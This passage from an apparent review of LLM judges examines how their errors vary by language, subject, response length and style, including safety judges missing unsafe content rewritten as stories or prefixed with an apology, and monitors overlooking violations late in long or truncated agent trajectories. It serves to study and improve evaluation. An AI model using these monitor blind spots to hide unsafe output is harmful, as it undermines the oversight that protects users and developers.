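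Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which they tested on the safety prompts and the harder chat questions. The highest- and lowest-scoring languages were about 0.6 points apart for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.7 to 1.3 points apart for Qwen3-32B. The acceptance gaps ran from 14 to 33 points. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, although Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges. The multilingual studies with the newest judges used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all cheaper models, and tested their accuracy and consistency, not whether their scores shift between languages. None of these studies shows how large the shift is in the strongest current models.

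### Leniency, lower accuracy and inconsistency

Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests in both English and a second language. In English the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, so it reports an unsafe rate of 22%. The table shows what it would report in the second language if it had different faults there (the numbers are invented):

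| Fault in the second language | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 75% | 1% | 15.8% |
| Less accurate | 75% | 15% | 27.0% |
| Equally accurate, but wrong about different answers | 90% | 5% | 22.0% |

Leniency in the second language makes the model look safer there, and lower accuracy makes it look less safe. In the last row, the judge's errors don't distort the comparison, even though translating an answer often changes the judge's verdict. This happens for about 11% of answers if the judge's mistakes in the two languages are independent.

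A count of changed verdicts therefore says little about distortion unless it also shows whether the changes mostly go one way. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, provides both. The test used the 419 items of LLMBar, a benchmark in which one of two answers objectively follows an instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each item into Chinese and also into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges then chose the better answer, with the two answers in both orders:

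| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts changed by translation into Chinese | Verdicts changed by swapping the order in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

Translation into Chinese changed about as many verdicts as swapping the order of two English answers did, so much of the change may be general instability. Instability is a weaker explanation for the fall in accuracy. For GPT-4.1 Mini, roughly 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, but instability alone would make the two numbers about equal.

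A shifted scale can't explain the fall either, because both answers in each pair are in the same language. The translations might explain some of it. No bilingual person checked them, and a translation that repaired the flaw in the worse answer would make a correct verdict look wrong. After Yin removed 19 items with suspicious changes in length or numbers, translation into Chinese still changed 9.8% to 13.8% of the verdicts.

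Yin also had the judges compare a correct English answer with its Chinese translation. They declared a tie 82% to 98% of the time, but when they did choose, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and the English in 2.6%. The same judge can therefore be less accurate in Chinese and slightly biased in favour of Chinese answers.

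*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) also found that the order of answers matters. The test makes answer pairs by damaging good answers, for example by cutting sentences or altering numbers. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When KC swapped the two answers, the judge gave the same verdict 63% of the time in English and 48% in Swahili. Its accuracy was 81.5% in English and 66.0% in Swahili.

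The judge was 66% accurate in Swahili, which is better than the near coin flip KC describes. Its inconsistent verdicts didn't strongly favor the first or the second position. All the items in each language came from ten original answers, so part of the difference between languages may be chance. The result is a reason to test small judges before using them in Swahili, but it doesn't establish how much worse they are.

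#### Why agreement scores can exaggerate the problem

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on five tasks covering 25 languages in total. They treated each language as a separate rater and used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between the languages. The abstract gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the paper's results average 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

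These values can be low even when a judge's verdicts mostly match across languages, because kappa falls when nearly all the labels are the same. The judges saw only correct reference answers, so a good judge would label nearly all of them "correct". On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 was right 97.7% of the time and its kappa was only 0.14. At that accuracy, this kappa means that its verdicts in two languages matched on about 96% of the answers.

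Every answer was correct, so a judge could err only by rejecting a good one. The study therefore can't show whether the judges were also more lenient in some languages, meaning more willing to accept bad answers. It does show that their verdicts agreed more closely with the English ones for Spanish and German than for languages such as Telugu. On mathematics questions, Llama 3.3's English and Telugu verdicts had a kappa of only 0.002.

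Fu and Liu found that neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably made the verdicts more consistent. Asking the judge to explain its grade helped on both tasks where they tried it. They recommend a majority vote of three open-weight judges. For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the vote beat the least consistent judge on four of the five tasks but the most consistent one on only two, so it mainly protects against choosing an inconsistent judge.

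The distinction between raw and chance-corrected agreement is even clearer in Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe, helpful or a refusal. The responses came from GPT-4o-mini, in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. On 300 responses about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, three of the judges' safety labels compared as follows:

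| Judge | Matching labels across languages | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined |
| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 |

GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same label in every language, but a judge that ignored the responses could be just as consistent. Command-A gave nearly all the responses one label, so its few exceptions lower its alpha sharply. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its labels between languages most often but still had the highest alpha of the six, because it used both labels often enough for its agreement across languages to be informative.

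The judges also disagreed in English, where Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of these responses unsafe and the other judges labeled far fewer unsafe. Replacing the judge could therefore change the reported rate of unsafe responses more than translating the responses would. Since Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no reference labels, their results don't show which judge was right.

### Which way does the judge err?

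In the joint exercise by government institutes, humans also labeled the models' responses in each language. Vij and colleagues report that the judge disagreed with the human labels in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. By the human labels, the share of acceptable responses in every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English share. In Japanese and Telugu, the judge therefore disagreed with the humans roughly often enough to hide or double the safety gap the exercise was meant to measure.

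Whether the judge would do so depends on the direction of its errors, which a disagreement rate doesn't measure. Disagreement about 10% of responses could lower the measured unsafe rate by 10 points, raise it by 10 or leave it unchanged, depending on the mix of missed unsafe responses and false alarms.

The Japanese team published enough detail to settle this for 400 responses from each of the two models:

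| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable responses the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses the judge flagged | 0 | 0 |
| **Unacceptable rate, humans** | **20.3%** | **7.5%** |
| **Unacceptable rate, judge** | **10.3%** | **2.8%** |

The judge's only errors were unacceptable responses that it missed. It caught 51% of Model 1's unacceptable responses and 37% of Model 2's, so it made both models look safer and reduced the difference between them from almost 13 points to 7.5. If the judge had been nearly unbiased in English, its 10-point error for Model 1 would have been large enough to hide that the model was 10 points less safe in Japanese than in English.

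In Swahili, the Kenyan team saw errors in the opposite direction, with the judge marking some safe responses as unsafe. The judge also counted more responses as refusals than the humans did. In Japanese it missed many refusals, and in Farsi it usually detected a refusal only when it came at the start of a response. These errors would distort a comparison of refusal rates between Japanese and Swahili, because they lower the measured rate in Japanese and raise it in Swahili.

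The judge and human annotators usually disagree because a response gives a warning followed by harmful content. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response as factual and cautious, but the human annotator thought it helped the user go ahead.

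This mistake isn't necessarily about language, because many responses to the Japanese and Telugu prompts were in English. In the Japanese test, 62% of the outputs on one set of prompts were in English, and one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English.

The disagreement rates also don't give a fair ranking of the languages. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether responses were acceptable, so French's 8.3% disagreement rate probably includes disagreements about what counts as a refusal. Prompts that try to override a model's instructions caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included them, but the Cantonese and Farsi tests left them out. Annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have increased agreement.

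### How often do researchers check?

Few published studies let a reader work out the direction of a judge's errors in each language. A search for the 2026 review covered titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and found 650 papers that mentioned language models as judges. Only 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource work, and 33 of those used a judge to evaluate outputs.

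Of these 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. Eight did not directly check the judge, and three of those graded text in low-resource languages. Fifteen papers each used judges from only one model family, so they had no grades from a differently trained model for comparison.

Even the papers that checked their judge often did so in only some of the languages. In one example from the review, developers built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

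## Do judges make more mistakes in some subjects than in others?

Researchers can translate an answer to test whether a judge grades it differently in another language, but they can't convert an answer from one subject to another in the same way. To compare a judge's errors between subjects, they need separate reference labels for each subject, usually from experts who also disagree with one another. Most studies cover one subject and use their own judge, instructions and raters, so a difference between two studies' results may not be caused by the subject.

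*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) is an exception. An LLM judge and human experts each chose the better of two answers. In dietetics, the judge agreed with the experts on 64% of choices, while the experts agreed with each other on 75%. In mental health, the figures were 60% and 72%. The judge therefore fell short of the experts by almost the same amount in both subjects, 11 points in dietetics and 12 in mental health. The judge is too old for the agreement rates themselves to be much evidence about current models.

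Later judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional tasks, GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.61 with the experts, whose kappa with each other was 0.59. The judges in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reached 0.77 to 0.84 on three scores, within the range for pairs of human experts. The results for law conflict. A panel of judges matched three legal experts on 50 exam answers in *LEXam* (2025), but *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that automatic grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam diverged substantially from human grades.

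So there is no simple ranking of subjects by how well judges grade them, and these agreement figures don't show which way the judges err.

### Similar agreement, opposite errors

*QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. Eleven experts graded 925 answers that ten models gave to 100 of its open questions. Three judges, each given the official answers, graded the same responses. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check in Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o graded answers against official replies from the National Fire Agency, and two of the researchers graded the same answers by hand.

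The published counts give these error rates:

| Subject and judge | Agreement with humans | Correct answers failed | Wrong answers passed | Bias in measured accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.4% | 10.1% | 11.2% | −0.4 |
| Architecture, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 8.5% | 15.9% | +2.6 |
| Architecture, Qwen3-VL | 87.0% | 7.1% | 20.0% | +5.2 |
| Fire-safety law, GPT-4o | 88.3% | 15.0% | 3.2% | −9.9 |

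All four judges agree with humans 87% to 89% of the time, but Qwen3-VL is lenient and GPT-4o is strict. If a model answered 70% of questions correctly in both architecture and law, and the judges' error rates stayed the same, the model would score 71.0% in architecture when graded by Qwen3-VL and 60.5% in law when graded by GPT-4o.

These differences can't be attributed to subject alone, because the judges, instructions and raters also differ. On the architecture answers alone, changing the judge shifts the bias by more than 5 points. A plausible cause of the strictness in law is short reference answers, which could have the same effect in any subject. Chae and colleagues found that GPT-4o mostly failed correct answers when the agency's official reply was short, because it penalised details that the reply didn't contain.

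The choice of judge can also change which skill a model seems to lack. Prakash and colleagues separate questions about designing a component from questions about implementing one, and report that 23 of 30 models do worse on implementation, based on Claude's grades. GPT-5.2 scores 7.0 points lower on implementation than on design when Claude grades it, 1.4 points lower when Gemini does, and 2.5 points higher when Qwen does. Averaged over the ten main models, the gap is 6.5 points with Claude as the judge and about 1 point with either of the others. Claude agreed best with the experts overall, but the study doesn't report error rates by skill, so we can't tell which judge's gap is closest to the truth.

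### Does a judge need to be able to solve the problem?

A judge that can't work out the answer to a question may rely mostly on how plausible a response sounds, so it may pass a fluent wrong answer. This would inflate scores most in hard subjects, where the model being tested also gives more wrong answers. Suppose a judge passes every correct answer, but also passes 5% of wrong answers in an easy subject and 30% in a hard one. A model that is right 90% of the time in the easy subject and 60% in the hard one would score 90.5% and 72%, so the measured gap would be 18.5 points instead of 30.

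There is some evidence that judges make more mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala showing that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. But this doesn't show that the judges were unable to solve those questions. A direct test would compare a judge's errors on questions it can and can't answer.

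The architecture study comes close to such a test for judges that do have the reference answer. According to the experts, Claude answered 55 of the 100 questions correctly and Gemini 72, yet Claude's verdicts matched the experts' slightly more often than Gemini's did. Even if all of Claude's grading errors were on the 45 questions it got wrong, it would still have graded about three quarters of the responses to those questions correctly. A judge with the reference answer can evidently grade many questions correctly that it can't solve.

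A reference answer may not fully remove the weakness. Gemini passed 8 of its own 28 wrong answers (29%), compared with 16% of all wrong answers, which suggests that it sometimes made the same mistake as a judge that it had made when answering. Claude showed no such pattern, passing 3 of its own 45 wrong answers (7%) and 11% of all wrong answers. These counts are small, and a preference for its own writing could also explain Gemini's result.

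*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models as candidates and as judges. Eight models and 42 people answered three new essay questions written for a mock Thai bar exam, and examiners graded the essays without knowing that models had written some of them. The eight models then joined a panel of 26 judges that graded fifteen of the essays. The judges had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer. Three human examiners had the same materials.

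The researchers conclude that a model's exam score doesn't predict how it judges. But they measured how far a judge sided with two of the examiners against the third. A more natural measure of judging skill is a judge's average correlation with all three examiners. Based on their table, this average is higher for the three models with the best exam scores (0.63) than for the other five (0.42). With eight models and fifteen essays, the difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to dismiss the link between solving and judging.

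### Finding the error and giving the marks anyway

A judge can also spot a mistake and then deduct too little for it. The best evidence comes from *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 224 handwritten answers from high-school mathematics exams, sixteen for each of fourteen problems. The researchers also had smaller language models write 224 student-style solutions to the same problems. Experts marked both sets. Four judges then marked them using the reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme, so not knowing the answer can't explain much of their error.

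The table gives each judge's mean squared error (the average of the squared difference between its mark and the expert's) and the share of answers on which it was off by two marks or more:

| Judge | Students: squared error | Students: off by 2+ | Models: squared error | Models: off by 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 26.3% | 1.42 | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 28.7% | 1.24 | 12.8% |
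| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 41.1% | 2.55 | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 48.7% | 7.12 | 43.4% |

A second human marked 50 of the students' answers. The squared error was 0.18, and the two humans never differed by two marks, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

In one case, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x* and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Gemini marked this as a major error but gave credit for the later steps because they followed from it. It awarded 11 marks out of 14, and the expert awarded 2. In another case, Gemini flagged that the student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence and had then got a sum wrong, but it gave 10 marks where the expert gave 5. It also gave one student full marks for unwritten steps, on the grounds that the final answer implied them.

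Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 answers on which Gemini was off by at least two marks. They attribute 26 to how severely it penalised an error, 20 to gaps in the student's logic, and 18 to missing steps or unusual presentation. They describe the judge as generally too permissive. But the paper reports squared errors, which don't show whether a mark was too high or too low, and it doesn't give the average difference in marks, so readers can't tell how much this leniency would raise a class's average.

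Better instructions didn't help much. Gemini was off by two or more marks on 28.7% of answers, and on 34.8% when asked to verify its work first. When the judges also saw two marked answers to the same problem, Gemini and Qwen still matched the expert's exact mark less than 40% of the time. This fits research that Chehbouni and colleagues review, in which judges often applied their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

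It is less clear why the judges did worse on students' work. The steps in the students' errors were much harder for language models to predict than those in the models' errors, which may make them harder to grade. Handwriting recognition and translation may also have garbled some of the students' answers in ways the researchers' checks missed. Untidy presentation probably isn't the main cause, because when 72 badly graded answers were rewritten in a standard format, the grades for only 11% of them came within two marks of the expert's.

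Even within one subject, a judge may grade models and people with different accuracy, which matters for any study that compares the two. DeepSeek had the smallest gap in accuracy of the four judges, but only because it graded the models nearly as badly as it graded the people.

### When the experts disagree

Mathematics examiners with a detailed marking scheme can agree almost perfectly, but law examiners sometimes can't. In the Thai study, the three human examiners agreed well among themselves on ten of the fifteen essays, as did three of the strongest judges, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for each group. On the other five essays, which all answered the same question, alpha was 0.68 for the judges but −0.34 for the humans, which is worse than chance.

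Three essays caused most of the trouble. Each reached the right conclusion about a company's liability without citing the decisive section of the code, an exception for people who act in good faith. The grading rules allow at most 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 points for one with good reasoning. They don't say which applies when the key citation is missing. The average scores out of 10 were:

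| Grader | Three disputed essays | Other twelve essays |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Examiner B | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Examiner C | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.0 | 6.3 |

All three of these judges mentioned the missing section in their explanations but gave it less weight than Examiner A did. Of the 26 judges, 22 scored the disputed essays at or near the level of Examiners B and C. Three scored them between that level and Examiner A's, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came near Examiner A, though not consistently.

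Whether judges are too lenient here depends on which examiner supplies the reference labels. The three judges in the table score the disputed essays more than 4 points too high by Examiner A's labels, but about a point too low by B's and C's. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel will favour the majority's reading and exclude a legitimate minority one. The evidence is one question in one exam, but any subject that rewards reasoning as well as conclusions could have a similar gap in its grading rules.

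Weaker judges had other problems with the same rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every one of the fifteen essays either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks for a correct conclusion even when it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its own explanation. A judge like that would overstate a model's ability most in subjects where models reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning.

Disagreement between humans also varies within a subject. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges could predict which of two pieces of code a developer had chosen. Claude Sonnet 4 was right for 68% of code completions, 65% of chat answers and 54% of requested edits, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. A majority vote of human annotators matched the developer's choice in 83%, 70% and 67%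 of cases, on a sample of 30. Edits were hardest for the humans too, so the task partly explains the judge's low score there.

### Is the model weaker in law than in mathematics?

To support a claim like this, an evaluator has to know the grading bias in both subjects or remove it from both. Reference answers help most when a question has one short answer and the reference is complete. They didn't stop the mathematics judges from being too generous, and they led the fire-safety judge to fail correct answers that said more than the reference. Using several judges doesn't solve this, because averaging can't remove an error the judges share, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out.

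Program tests can replace the judge completely. In one experiment by Prakash and colleagues, models designed the memory of a chip and a simulator calculated its area and energy use. A design passed if it stayed within fixed limits on both, so the result did not depend on any judge's understanding of computer architecture. But a test covers only what its authors chose to measure. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, developers choosing a code completion gave more weight to clarity than the judges did, and a test of whether the code runs would not measure clarity.

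In mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so an invalid proof won't pass just because it sounds convincing. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and the model has to be able to write formal proofs, which is a different skill from explaining a solution in words.

These tools are much easier to apply to mathematics than to legal essays, and using them in only one of the subjects can make the comparison worse. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time in both. If a judge with the fire-safety error rates grades both subjects, the model scores 60.5% in each. Both scores are too low, but the comparison is correct. If the evaluator then grades the mathematics with a program that makes no errors, the mathematics score rises to 70% and the model appears 9.5 points weaker in law.

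Even with perfect grading in both subjects, 70% in law wouldn't be equivalent to 70% in mathematics, because one exam may be harder. Comparing the model with human candidates in each subject gives a common reference point. On the three Thai essay questions, for example, the eight models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the 42 people averaged 12.0. Human examiners graded both groups. If a judge had graded them, the comparison would have depended on the judge being equally accurate on essays by people and by models. None of the judges in the mathematics study was equally accurate on work by the two groups.

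## Do the length and the style of a response change how well it is judged?

Evaluators choose the language and subject of a test, but the length and tone of the responses depend largely on the model, so almost any change of condition can alter them. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) may make answers more apologetic, and a harder task usually produces a longer record of the model's work. If a judge makes more mistakes on long or apologetic text, its error rates will differ between the conditions even if they affect the judge in no other way.

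### Evidence that judges overlook in long texts

Long texts cause grading errors in three ways. The judge may overlook evidence, the evaluator's software may cut the text to fit the judge's length limit, or the judge may reject the text as too long, which drops the item from the results. A better judge would overlook less, but it still couldn't find evidence that was cut before the text reached it.

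Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared judges on pairs of answers to questions about long texts. The judge had to pick the better answer. One of the judges was Kev-4B, a small open model that returns probabilities without writing any text. On the 216 pairs that fit within its limit, accuracy varied with the length of the text as follows:

| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
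|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| **Number of pairs** | **59** | **59** | **48** | **41** | **9** |

Kev-4B was about as accurate as the larger judges on the shortest texts, but its accuracy fell by almost 19 points at 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 averaged 81% and showed no clear decline. So the effect of length depends heavily on the judge, and validating these judges on short texts wouldn't have shown which would stay accurate on longer ones.

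The last column is weak evidence. Kev-4B's 44% is four correct choices out of nine, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 19% to 73%. Haiku's drop in accuracy at 32,000 tokens could also be due to chance.

In that test, the long text was the material the answers were about. In tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), it is the record of what the model did, called a trajectory. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of trajectories and asks the grader to choose the better one in each pair. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several graders did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for graders that saw both trajectories at once, probably because this doubles the amount of text.

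The result for inputs above 32,000 tokens must be based on few pairs. The longest single trajectory, including the descriptions of its tools, has 29,622 tokens, so an input can exceed 32,000 only when it contains two trajectories. Even in the category with the longest trajectories, two average ones total about 13,000 tokens.

The pattern is different when length is counted in turns instead of tokens. The prompted judges were right 60.2% of the time on trajectories of up to five turns, 71.8% at 16 to 20 turns, and 65.8% at 31 or more. Many of the short trajectories came from a test of whether the agent needed a tool at all, and only one of the twelve judges scored above 70% on that test. Reward models, which score each trajectory separately, fell to 52.0% accuracy at 31 or more turns.

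*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed judgments. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or wrong, and 20 models then tried to reproduce the labels. On the longest quarter of the trajectories, the models' accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy at locating the first error by 11 to 22 points. The errors they missed included small factual errors in long texts. Gemini 3 Flash lost much less accuracy when it reasoned before answering.

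Overlooked evidence may not explain all of this decline. Finding the first error among sixteen steps is harder than finding it among four, even for a judge that reads every step equally well. Long trajectories can also contain a different mix of good and wrong steps, because failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four sets of tasks. Suppose a judge recognises 70% of wrong steps and 90% of good ones, whatever the length. It will judge 87% of steps correctly if 15% of them are wrong, but only 78% if 60% are wrong. Its accuracy would fall by 9 points even though length had no effect on its error rates.

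### Text that the judge never receives

A judge can appear to detect misbehaviour in text it hasn't seen. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each. A 14-billion-parameter judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault didn't change the reply, so the judge's input was the same for the faulty run as for the clean one. The judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault.

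The judge flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so those figures don't show that it could detect the faults. Its Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, was zero. When Mohammadi had the same model check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean runs.

Cutting a transcript before the misbehaviour begins has the same effect. The judge can flag the run only by mistake, at the rate at which it flags clean runs. If a share c of the misbehaving runs have all their evidence in the missing part, then:

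sensitivity after cutting = (1 − c) × sensitivity on complete text + c × false-positive rate

Suppose a judge normally flags 90% of misbehaving runs and 5% of clean ones. If shortening the transcripts removes the evidence from 40% of the misbehaving runs, the judge flags only 56% of all misbehaving runs. Shortening hides the misbehaviour in whichever part of a transcript is cut, whether that is the beginning or the end.

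Evaluators commonly shorten the records they give to judges. In a test on web agents, Subramanian kept at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step and 12,000 characters of the final web page, and left out the screenshots. The judges that write text recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Subramanian didn't repeat the test with complete records, so we can't tell how much the shortening contributed to the missed successes.

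When an evaluator shortens a judge's input, what they keep matters as well as how much. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge found 32 percentage points more of the errors in a model's answer when it also had the source the model had worked from. A reference answer alone didn't help. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false positives by more than two thirds. An evaluator who has to shorten the input should therefore keep the source, even if that means cutting other context.

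### Items that are too long to grade

If a judge rejects an item, the evaluator has to decide how to count it. In Subramanian's long-text comparison, the judge d1-ultra could take only 32,000 tokens and left 92 of the 243 pairs unanswered. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the pairs it answered, or 45.9% if the unanswered ones counted as wrong, but neither figure estimates how well it judges long texts.

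Dropping the rejected items from a study of misbehaviour is safe only if the model misbehaved as often in them as in the rest. Fan and colleagues' finding that failed runs tend to be longer suggests that the two rates will often differ. Suppose 20% of the long runs don't fit and the rate of misbehaviour in the rest is 10%. The true rate over all the long runs could be anything from 8%, if none of the missing runs contains misbehaviour, to 28%, if all of them do. Automated audits, in which a model also writes the test, can lose transcripts in the same way.

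The limit can also affect languages differently. One model that Zhou and colleagues examined needed about 2.6 times as many tokens for the same answers in Hebrew as in English. A transcript of 20,000 tokens in English would then take about 52,000 in Hebrew, so a judge with a 32,000-token limit would accept only the English version.

### Do models misbehave more in long tasks?

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of short tasks and 15% of long ones. In short tasks the judge catches 90% of the misbehaviour and flags 5% of the clean runs, so it reports a rate of 13.5%. The table shows what it would report for the long tasks (the numbers are invented):

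| Problem in long tasks | Misbehaving runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 17.8% |
| The judge overlooks evidence | 60% | 5% | 13.3% |
| A cut removes 40% of the evidence | 56% | 5% | 12.7% |
| The worst fifth of runs don't fit | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| False alarms accumulate | 90% | 18% | 28.8% |

In the fourth row, the model misbehaves in 35% of the runs that don't fit and 10% of the others. The true increase is 5 points, but overlooked, cut and dropped evidence each hide it or make it look like a slight decrease.

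The last row exaggerates the increase instead. Suppose the judge checks every step and flags the whole run if any step looks wrong. If it wrongly flags each clean step with probability f, independently of the others, then a clean run of n steps is flagged with this probability:

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the chance of a false alarm at each step, f, is 0.5% and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a run is about 5% for ten steps and 18% for forty. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the increase smaller. But a judge that checks each step carefully can still make performance on long tasks look worse than it is.

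The published evidence points more towards undercounting. Fan and colleagues found that the models they examined most closely labelled steps "correct" too often. Wang and colleagues found that judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long run if the earlier turns had been harmless and successful. If a judge with these faults rates a model as behaving equally well in long tasks, that is weak evidence that it does. If the same judge found more failures in long tasks, that would be more convincing, provided that its false alarms hadn't also increased.

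Judges that compare two trajectories can also prefer the longer one whether or not its extra steps are useful, which KC calls trajectory-length bias. Wang and colleagues found that judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls over one that answered directly.

The labelling rule also matters when researchers ask where in a task misbehaviour occurs. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, later steps that depend on an error also count as wrong until the agent corrects it. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but a single early mistake can make many later steps count as wrong. To find out whether models start to misbehave late, it is better to count first errors at each step as a share of the runs that were error-free until then. Unfortunately, judges' accuracy fell most on long trajectories when they had to locate the first error.

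### Safety judges and writing style

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a definition that separates style from content. Let x be a question with its answer, s the judge's score, and T a rewriting that changes the tone or presentation but keeps the facts and the logic. An unbiased judge satisfies:

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

That is, rewriting the answer shouldn't change the judge's average score.

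Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how style affects four open safety judges. They had a language model rewrite 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses as bullet points, as news and as stories. People who labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels gave the same labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the responses were.

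Bullet points slightly improved all four judges' accuracy. Storytelling had much larger effects:

| Judge | Unsafe missed: original | Unsafe missed: story | Safe flagged: original | Safe flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The first three judges became more lenient. HarmBench's false-negative rate rose by 24 percentage points, or twelve more missed responses. LLaMA Guard became slightly stricter, but the net changes in its error rates amount to only four of its 100 verdicts, so this may be chance.

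Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether an apology makes a response seem safer. They added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of responses and changed nothing else, so any harmful content remained. Eleven judges compared each response with its apologetic copy. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a margin of about 98 percentage points.

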